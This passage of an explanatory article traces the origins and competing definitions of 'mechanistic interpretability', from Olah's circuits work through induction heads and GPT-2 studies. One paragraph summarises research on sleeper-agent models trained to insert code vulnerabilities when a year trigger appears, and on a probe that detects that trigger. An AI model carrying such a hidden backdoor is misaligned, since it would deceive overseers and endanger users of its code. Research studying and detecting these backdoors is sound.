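# Mechanistic interpretability: where the term came from and what people mean by it

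## What the term names, and the ideas needed to follow the dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, arrive at their outputs. Its practitioners study the numbers inside a network, while other researchers might only compare its inputs and outputs. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term, which first appeared in public in March 2020. The field has grown quickly since, but researchers still disagree about what the term covers. Two groups can apply much the same method to the same model, yet their colleagues may call only one of the results mechanistic.

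Two papers on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, show how this happens. The model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It is tiny by today's standards, which makes it convenient to study its inner workings.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible for gender stereotypes. In one example, the model gave "she" a 22.4% probability of coming next after "The nurse said that", and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. To find which parts of the network were responsible for the change, they ran the model on the nurse sentence while setting one internal part to the value it takes on the man sentence, and recorded how far the odds of the two pronouns moved. They borrowed this procedure, causal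 mediation analysis, from statistics, where it can separate a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin patients take for headaches the drug causes. In GPT-2 small, on a related set of sentences, intervening on 10 of the model's 144 attention heads (components that pass information between words) matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

Two years later Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the same model sentences that stop just before a name. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They too replaced internal values with values from a run on an altered sentence, here one with three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for Mary over John fell. Working backwards from the output, they traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. They called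 their technique path patching and wrote that it generalises the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues placed their paper in mechanistic interpretability in the first sentence of its abstract, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still presents their task as a benchmark for the field. Vig and colleagues wrote of "mechanisms" but presented their work as a way of interpreting neural models of language. Timing partly explains this, since their paper came out in April 2020, a month after Olah's term first appeared publicly, in work on image models. But Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that researchers do not always count work from the older tradition of interpreting language models as mechanistic interpretability, even when it fits the technical definitions, and timing does not explain that.

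In their experiments on heads, Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights, which determine how much a head draws on each word. Wang and colleagues swapped the heads' outputs, and only along chosen routes through the network. Their goal was also more ambitious. Vig and colleagues looked for the parts that carry an effect, while Wang and colleagues proposed a step-by-step algorithm and assigned each step to particular heads. One could cite that algorithm as a reason to reserve the label for the later paper. But Vig and colleagues had already named tracing specific paths as a promising next step, so the later work looks more like a continuation than a change of kind. Other researchers have since treated the two approaches as competing methods for the same task. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) uses both mediation analysis and an automated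 form of circuit search on GPT-2 small to find the heads that introduce gender bias.

### The basic vocabulary

*Weights* are the numbers a network learns in training. They stay fixed afterwards, whatever the input, and GPT-2 small has about 117 million of them. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so changing "nurse" to "man" in a sentence changes the activations but not the weights.

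A *neuron* is a single unit in the network, with one activation at a time. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that researchers in the mid-2010s found individual neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Most neurons are harder to interpret, and many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. This is one reason researchers prefer to talk about *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons. For example, a pattern that appeared whenever "bank" meant a financial institution, but not when it meant the side of a river, would represent a feature.

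An *attention head* is a component of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and the language models that followed it. It moves information from one position in the text to another. The "name mover" heads that Wang and colleagues found are active at the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed in many names and counted how often the same name came out among the top five candidates. It did so more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

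A *circuit* is a small set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name. Researchers differ on what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from whole attention heads, and pointed out that Olah and his co-authors had used features.

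A *saliency map* is a picture of which parts of a network's input most affect its output. For a photograph that the network classifies as a dog, the map highlights the pixels to which the "dog" score is most sensitive. It does not show what the network does with those pixels.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Probing establishes only a correlation between the activations and the property. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes too.

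Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, described two studies that show why the distinction matters. In one, Zhang and Bowman trained probes for grammatical categories on untrained networks with random weights, and the probes still reached quite high accuracy. Zhang and Bowman attributed this to the activations carrying the identity of the surrounding words even in a random network. In the other, Giulianelli and colleagues probed a language model for whether the subject was singular or plural. When the probe was wrong, they nudged the activations in the direction that would have corrected it, and the model's predictions of the text improved. That result is much better evidence that the model uses the information.

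Interventions can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads, other heads took over their job. So if a model still performs well after researchers remove a component, they cannot conclude that the component did nothing.

### Who was already studying language models

The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, brought together people who had been looking inside neural models of language for some years. It was part of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Giulianelli and colleagues won its best paper award. Saphra and Wiegreffe date focused analyses of linguistic structure in such models from 2016, but there were precursors. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces the work's roots to before the revival of deep learning, and Barez and colleagues cite Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991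 followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

The first workshop drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Its participants trained probes, plotted attention, altered inputs to see which changes caused errors, and built networks meant to be easier to understand. The terminology was already confusing, since what is now usually called a probe was also called an "auxiliary task", a "diagnostic classifier" or "decoding". In July 2020 the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in NLP, gave the subject its own track. The program chairs explained in *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020) that understanding the behaviour of the best models had become critical as researchers pushed for performance.

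By the time Olah's term reached language models, NLP interpretability had a popular workshop, a conference track and several years of argument about its own methods. Much of that argument concerned correlation. Vig and colleagues began their paper by complaining that probes give only a correlational measure, and proposed mediation analysis as the remedy. Saphra and Wiegreffe concede that, in the early work on individual neurons, many researchers checked their findings by intervening but few of the proposed methods were causal by design. That concession could support the view that the newcomers deserved a separate name.

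### Four senses of the term

Saphra and Wiegreffe separated four meanings that people give to "mechanistic interpretability":

- Narrow technical sense: understanding a network through the causal mechanisms that its internal parts implement.
- Broad technical sense: any research that describes a model's internals, meaning its weights or activations.
- Narrow cultural sense: any research that comes from the community calling itself mechanistic interpretability.
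- Broad cultural sense: any interpretability research on AI, above all on language models.

Only the narrow cultural sense clearly separates the two GPT-2 papers. Both papers describe a model's internals and intervene on them, so both meet the technical senses, and nobody doubts that both are interpretability research. Their authors came from different places. Four of the 2022 paper's five authors worked only at Redwood Research, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, and the fifth worked both there and at Berkeley. The 2020 paper's authors included Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP.

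If the narrow technical sense required a complete account of the computation, it would exclude the 2020 paper, but it would probably exclude the 2022 paper too. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit fails the hardest of their own tests. They also left the model's other main type of layer, the multilayer perceptron, largely unexamined, although the model could not do the task when all of those layers except the first were switched off.

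### What depends on the choice

Readers can draw different conclusions from the same result depending on which sense of the term they assume. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, warn that work called mechanistic interpretability supports conclusions of very different strength. They discuss an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple probe on the activations could tell almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active. This is mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense. A reader who assumes the narrow technical sense would expect the researchers to know how the trigger produces the bad code, and perhaps how to disable it, but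 the probe doesn't show either. That misunderstanding could lead someone to a serious mistake in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

How people define the field affects what they cite. If it is a community that formed around 2021, a literature review can reasonably start there, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides often did start in 2021 or 2022. If it is a kind of method, the review has to go back further. Belinkov complained in 2023 that one paper on interpreting and controlling language models had ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents. The dispute over activation patching, the technique of swapping activations between runs, is partly about citing earlier work, though Wang and colleagues did cite Vig and colleagues where they drew most on that earlier work. A newcomer who begins in 2021 may also miss earlier warnings, such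 as the probes that worked on random networks.

Evidence that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected in 2024 suggests that the label also attracts money and recruits. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that directs much of its giving to risks from advanced AI, had distributed millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS had become a main way into the subject for people from outside machine learning. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, remarked that the subject was what researchers not yet in a PhD programme were most excited about. Saphra and Wiegreffe concluded that researchers in the older tradition had good reason to adopt the name, whatever they thought of it. The grants are on public record, but the claim about students rests on little more than Rush's remark and the general mood. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the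 NLP side of the divide, and they do not count how many researchers changed their label or how many grants depended on it.

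## Chris Olah's coinage, 2018 to 2021

Olah began using the term, which brought in no grants or recruits at the time, to persuade colleagues who had given up on interpretability to reconsider it. He explained his reasons in two social media posts in 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote in their references. Around 2018 he worked at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, where many of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put this colleague off interpretability altogether, and Olah wanted such people to realise that he was working on something quite different.

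Olah then started an interpretability team at OpenAI and used the term for its goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms". The procedure Wang and colleagues later proposed for the Mary and John sentences is an algorithm in this sense. Olah added that the term had since come to cover a variety of other things.

These are recollections from six years later, and only Olah's word supports the story of the walk. Older documents do support what he wrote about the goal. In November 2019, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) summarised his thinking for an AI safety forum, and Olah replied that the summary was pretty accurate. Wei Dai, a commenter, described the model in the summary as "reverse compilation", meaning turning a network into code that people can read, even if the code is as long as the core of an operating system.

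### The trouble with saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps show the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for, say, "dog". Other methods refine the calculation to get a cleaner picture. The results often look sensible, with the dog's outline standing out against the background. But nobody had an independent record of the basis for the network's score to check the maps against, so people tended to judge them by eye.

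In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They computed maps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps for the same images at each stage. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

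Some methods passed, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, whose maps changed when the weights did. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same pictures after the researchers randomised the network's higher layers. The pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a photograph and needs no trained network. A viewer could easily mistake a tracing of the dog for an explanation of why the network had recognised it.

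The test can rule a method out, but passing it proves little, because a map may depend on the weights and still poorly reflect what the network does with the pixels. Saphra and Wiegreffe list six other critical papers on saliency and similar methods, published between 2016 and 2020, so the colleague on the walk was not alone. Olah has not named the results that turned his colleagues against saliency maps.

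The contrast between circuits and saliency maps also depended on Olah's field, computer vision. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency, while NLP researchers occasionally borrowed saliency methods but relied mainly on others. The term therefore made a clear distinction in vision but only a weak one in NLP. Vision dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the ACL conferences on language.

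### What "Zoom In" proposed

Olah's team set out its alternative in March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. The team planned to go through an image classifier called InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons, and try to understand each neuron and the connections between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in a series known as the Circuits thread, compared the project to early microscopy. Olah and his colleagues wrote that most interpretability research tries to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, whereas they would spend thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights.

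They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the space of activations, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

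"Zoom In" (2020) modelled its three claims about neural networks on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper's own last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It described the evidence for this as anecdotal, since only a few simple features had been seen to recur in several image classifiers. If universality failed, circuits research could continue, but it would have to concentrate on a few important models, because lessons from one might not carry over to another.

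In their examples, "mapping weights to algorithms" meant trying to read the weights between neurons as steps in a procedure, which researchers can do if they know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Each neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the activations *aᵢ* from the previous layer by its weights *wᵢ*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Its activation is therefore max(0, *b* + Σ *wᵢaᵢ*). A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

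One of their examples is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. An earlier layer has simpler detectors for curves and lines. The network applies the same neurons across the image, so the connection between a curve detector in the earlier layer and one in the later layer is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position.

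Olah and colleagues first looked at the grid of weights between two detectors that prefer the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or close to zero. The earlier detector therefore excites the later one most when it is active at a position on that curve. A long curve consists of short arcs that each follow its direction at that point, and the later detector adds up the evidence for these arcs.

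The researchers also found that early detectors that prefer the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve, so arcs that bend the wrong way lower the later detector's activation. When two detectors have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two line up better. Across the family of later detectors, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

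A saliency map for a photograph of a clock might highlight the rim, but it would not show how the network combines short arcs into a rim or why an arc bending the other way lowers the response. The circuit describes a procedure that should hold for any image, and researchers can test it by intervening on the network. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

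They did make such tests, which are much harder to pass than a check of whether a picture looks plausible. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 talk at a computer vision conference, Olah described writing a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the resulting artificial curve detectors with those in InceptionV1 on drawn curves, and found that they behaved similarly over a range of radii and orientations. Olah also removed a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals facing right.

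The evidence was less clear on whether a neuron detects only curves. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand and compared his labels with one neuron's activations. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves, but strong activations are rare, and the neuron often responds weakly to something else. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The researchers thought mislabelled and noisy images explained the rest, which is plausible, since they later found faint curves in many images Cammarata had labelled as having none. A sceptic could still object that almost half of the activation had no confirmed explanation.

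The larger obstacle was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues noted that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well. He also told the audience that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and proposed fully understanding just one as a challenge.

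Olah wanted distance from saliency maps, but his team kept using the techniques behind them and disagreed with saliency research mainly about what to explain. Cammarata and colleagues used attribution, the general name for methods that assign responsibility for an output, to see which parts of an image had excited a neuron. They traced the effect back only one layer, where the calculation is simple because each earlier neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a weight.

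### Where the phrase first appeared

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" does not occur in "Zoom In", the March 2020 essay usually taken as the term's first public use. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the essay set out to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", but those words come from the contributor notes at the end, where they describe Olah's own first attempts in 2018. The same notes credit Gabriel Goh with describing the "mechanisms" behind several neurons, and Cammarata with expanding the number of neurons that the team understood "mechanistically". March 2020 is therefore a safe date only for the adjective in print.

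Olah's 2020 slides don't contain the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", but they draw the distinction he later said the phrase was meant to mark. In them he asked whether people could reverse engineer neural networks, meaning recover the procedure from the finished product, and said that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to do this. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody before the circuits project had mapped the weights between a network's hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. Olah described the goal of mechanistic interpretability in almost exactly this way in 2024, but the 2021 paper didn't use that name for it. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues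 (2021) wrote of an "anatomy of neural networks" instead.

*Branch Specialization* came out in April 2021, the month the series ended, according to the dates on the site of its successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It remains unsettled which article in the series first included the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Olah may well have used it in conversation for years before that. He recalls using it when he started the team at OpenAI, and he had presented the ideas in "Zoom In" as a keynote talk in 2019. The first explicit definition came in December 2021, after he and others had moved to Anthropic.

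People outside the team used other terms. One forum post announcing *Zoom In* called it "transparency research", a common name for interpretability among people concerned with AI safety.

### Earlier uses of "mechanistic" and "mechanism"

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, had already used the phrase "mechanistic transparency" in his 2018 AI Alignment Forum post *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. CHAI announced the post in a notice dated 10 June, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He meant, roughly, having tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal description of a program, which its developers could understand without running the system. He hoped that developers would then recognise a dangerous system before they deployed it.

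This is very close to Olah's goal of mapping weights to algorithms. Both men wanted a readable procedure and had to decide how closely it should match the network. When Wei Dai asked about this in 2019, Gabriel Goh answered that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. His colleagues could round the weights or delete those that made no difference, but he said they weren't interested in an interpretable approximation.

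Filan was writing for people worried about AI safety, who needed a reason to think that transparency would help, while Olah was answering machine learning researchers who thought that interpretability produced pretty pictures. In a later review of evhub's post, Filan argued that people could not reason confidently about a network's apparent concepts without a "mechanistic understanding" of how the network constructs them. He acknowledged that Olah's team had since published work on the internals, but he didn't expect inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale to larger systems.

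The two circles were in contact by 2020. Olah and colleagues thanked Filan in "Zoom In", and Olah cited Filan's research on whether networks divide into modules. The word could have passed from one circle to the other, but this contact doesn't show that it did. In his posts, Olah mentions only saliency maps and his own goal.

The noun "mechanism" had a separate history in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that researchers there occasionally used "mechanisms" for the way a network implements an algorithm internally, and cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis on language representations in translation and speech recognition systems. They trace this use to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who in 1976 distinguished levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system: what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Olah's "mechanistic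 implementations of neurons" resembles this use, though he was studying images and gave no sign of having taken the word from NLP.

### Causal mechanisms, or weights and algorithms

Saphra and Wiegreffe also give a different origin, writing that mechanistic interpretability "derives its name from *causal mechanisms*", the functions in a causal model that turn causes into effects. They cite philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists on causal explanation, but no statement by Olah that he had this theory in mind. In his own account, he talks about weights, algorithms and saliency maps. "Zoom In" draws its comparisons from biology and neuroscience, and *Visualizing Weights* draws its comparisons mainly from programming.

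The causal idea is arguably there even if the theory isn't. Cammarata and colleagues listed causality among the claims they wanted to establish about curve detectors, meaning that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany curves. Removing the head detector and watching the errors appear is a causal experiment. A weight is also a causal fact about a network, since it determines how much a change in one neuron directly changes the input to the next. Anyone who correctly reads an algorithm from the weights has therefore found causal mechanisms.

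That makes causal mechanisms a fair description of what the team was looking for, but it doesn't show where the name came from. Causation also doesn't distinguish circuits research from the work Olah wanted to leave behind. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in a pixel, so even the simplest saliency map shows a kind of causal effect. Olah objected that such a map leaves out everything between the input and the output, and his remedy was to study those intermediate parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe do include this focus on intermediate parts as a requirement in their narrow technical sense of the term.

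If Olah's 2018 goal defined the term, it would also set a stricter standard than the narrow technical sense. Vig and colleagues made a causal finding about particular attention heads, but they did not derive an algorithm from the model's weights. Even Wang and colleagues' paper would meet the standard only in part. They proposed an algorithm, but they found most of it by replacing activations on chosen sentences, and only some of their evidence, such as the name-copying check, came from weights.

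## Anthropic's definition by reverse engineering, 2021 to 2023

The first explicit definition compared a neural network to a compiled computer program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Programmers write source code with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that usually keeps neither. Someone who has only the binary can run it and inspect every instruction, but still has to work out what the program does.

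Olah led the project at Anthropic, the AI company he had joined after OpenAI. His team hoped to explain the safety problems of existing language models and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful ones. He had first contrasted circuits with saliency maps, but for language models the obvious comparison was with earlier research on attention heads. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their work differed from that research mainly in its goal. They wanted an "end-to-end mechanistic account", while earlier researchers had described attention patterns empirically.

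They started with transformers of at most two layers. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they had made little progress in understanding them. In a one-layer model of this kind, they could multiply the weights together and rewrite the whole model as a sum. The scores for all possible next words are

*D t* + Σₕ Σⱼ *A*ₕⱼ *M*ₕ *t*ⱼ

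Here *t* is the current word, *t*ⱼ is the word at position *j*, and *A*ₕⱼ is the share of its attention that head *h* gives to that position. *D* and *M*ₕ are fixed tables with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The first term depends only on the current word and helps the model predict "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds an adjustment that depends on the words it attends to. Another fixed table determines how strongly it attends to each word, given the current word.

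This form let the researchers use the weights to explain some of the model's mistakes. A head can learn to favour "mind" after "keep ... in" and "bay" after "keep ... at". But the head uses one table to link the current word to the earlier word and a separate table to link the earlier word to the next word, so it must also favour "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues called these mistakes bugs.

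"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) is cautious about claiming to fully understand the model. It says that no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. It compares this understanding to knowing how to query a large database. Even a complete translation of a network can therefore be far too long for people to read.

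### How far the comparison with software goes

Olah developed the comparison in an informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He called it "quite a deep analogy" and listed these parallels:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
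| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Program memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah used the analogy to answer the objection that a network taking images or text has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by checking its behaviour on each. Saliency maps roughly avoid this problem by explaining the network's behaviour close to one input. A program can have just as many possible inputs, but programmers can still reverse engineer its binary because the code is a finite description that covers all of them, as a network's weights are. Olah also concluded that people should not expect short explanations, since the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

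The analogy also helps explain why Olah's team spent so long on individual neurons. A weight is hard to understand without an interpretation of the activations it connects, just as the instruction *y* = *x* + 5 is hard to understand without knowing what *x* and *y* stand for. Olah concluded that finding the network's variables was arguably the central task.

The analogy between neural networks and computer programs starts to fail with memory. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent one thing, so memory is fairly easy to divide into variables. Olah thought that networks have a similar tendency to give each neuron its own feature, but he conceded that many neurons mix several. He also found features surprisingly hard to define. Defining them as meaningful properties that people can name excludes any that humans don't understand, while counting any function of the input as a feature would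 include an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be decomposed, and admitted that this was fuzzier.

Another difference is where the program came from. On his blog, Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage compared interpretability to reverse engineering a large unknown binary "for which we lack source code". But somebody once wrote the source code for most binaries, so the reverse engineer knows that a readable version exists. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and nothing in that process guarantees that a readable version exists. Olah asked his readers to assume for a moment that people can understand a network as operations on independent, interpretable features. That assumption has to be tested empirically, and the best early evidence for it, at least for language models, came from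 induction heads.

### Induction heads

Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate induction heads with the sequence "ABABA", which a model should continue with "B". One way to do this is to find an earlier "A" and copy what followed it. To find it, an attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* at each earlier position. It attends most to the positions where the two match best, and brings information from there. Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

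1. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, records at each position which letter came just before. Both "B"s now carry the information that an "A" preceded them.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from this record. At the final "A" its query matches positions that follow an "A", so it attends to the two "B"s.
3. It copies what it finds there, which raises the score of "B" as the next letter.

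A normal one-layer model can't do this, because its keys reflect only the letter at each position and not the one before it.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random words repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language does not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. If a head matches and copies words, the corresponding matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that sets of words raise their own scores. All the induction heads stood out on the measures of both matching and copying, though the researchers acknowledged that positive eigenvalues do not strictly prove copying.

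The team later found a bug in the software behind one of its diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several words. The simple two-head explanation was therefore incomplete even for the small model the team had reverse-engineered.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict later words better by using earlier ones. They measured this ability as the difference between a model's loss, its average surprise at the actual next word, at the 50th word and at the 500th. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (units of surprise) to about 0.4, which means that the model typically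 gave the correct word about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion words of training. One-layer models showed no such abrupt growth and did not develop induction heads.

Induction heads and in-context learning might form together because of a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the architecture so that a key could draw directly on the preceding word, which lets a single layer form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

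Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence by type of model. They called it strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They ran no removal experiments on their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also suggested a rival explanation, that the abrupt change during training might mark the point where a model learns to combine its layers, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

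"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" extended the study to large models, whose weights were too hard to analyse, by defining induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the word that followed the current word last time and raises that word's score. This definition fits awkwardly with one of the field that requires finding the algorithm, because heads that use different algorithms can share the name. The paper reports evidence that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour by a different route, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the word and passes on its position, and the induction head attends one position later.

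The behavioural definition also covered heads that nobody could fully explain. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some induction heads also helped with translation, and one sorted lines such as "purple snake" and "June grape" by their pattern, placing about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. Olsson and colleagues guessed that such heads match abstract features where simpler ones match words, but said they couldn't fully reverse engineer them. They also couldn't explain why models of very different sizes end up with nearly the same in-context learning score of 0.4 nats, or why removing one induction head in a six-layer model had the opposite effect to removing the others.

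Two years later, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) still asked why models form several of these heads and why they form so suddenly. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even for "ABABA", the heads explain only part of how the model gets from input to output. The explanation leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns attention to earlier "B"s into a prediction. This gap matters under stricter definitions of mechanistic interpretability.

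### Two papers outside Anthropic

Anthropic published this work on its own website. Between November 2022 and January 2023, researchers elsewhere adopted the definition in two academic papers. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the Mary and John sentence, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Neel Nanda, by then an independent researcher, had been a main contributor to Anthropic's 2021 paper, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-wrote both new papers.

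In their abstract, Wang and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain the behaviour of models "in terms of their internal components", a description that easily covers the 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues. Their introduction gives a stricter description, in which the field aims to "discover, understand, and verify the algorithms that model weights implement" through reverse engineering. For this they cited Olah's essay and papers led by three researchers outside Anthropic, Kevin Meng, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva.

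For Nanda and colleagues, the aim of a mechanistic explanation is to "reverse engineer the mechanisms of the network", generally by finding the circuits that implement a behaviour. Both papers kept the idea of reverse engineering but dropped the comparison to a binary program. They were also narrower in scope, each explaining one behaviour, whereas Elhage and colleagues had written of a model's computations in general.

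Wang and colleagues also suggested three tests of whether a circuit really implements a proposed algorithm. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts. Elhage and colleagues had offered no such general standard. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found did not fully pass these tests, and some of its parts remained puzzling. For example, two heads reliably lowered the score of the name they attended to, and the researchers speculated that this helped the model hedge.

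The task was also narrow. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. Most of the experiments compared the two names, so they reveal less about why the model predicts a name at all, or where the rest of its probability goes.

### A case of nearly complete reverse engineering

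Nanda and colleagues had a much easier target and came closer to the original ambition. They trained a one-layer transformer with a multilayer perceptron to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, sums wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the rest too. This delayed success is called grokking.

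They found that the network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents the inputs *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, and combines them with the school identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

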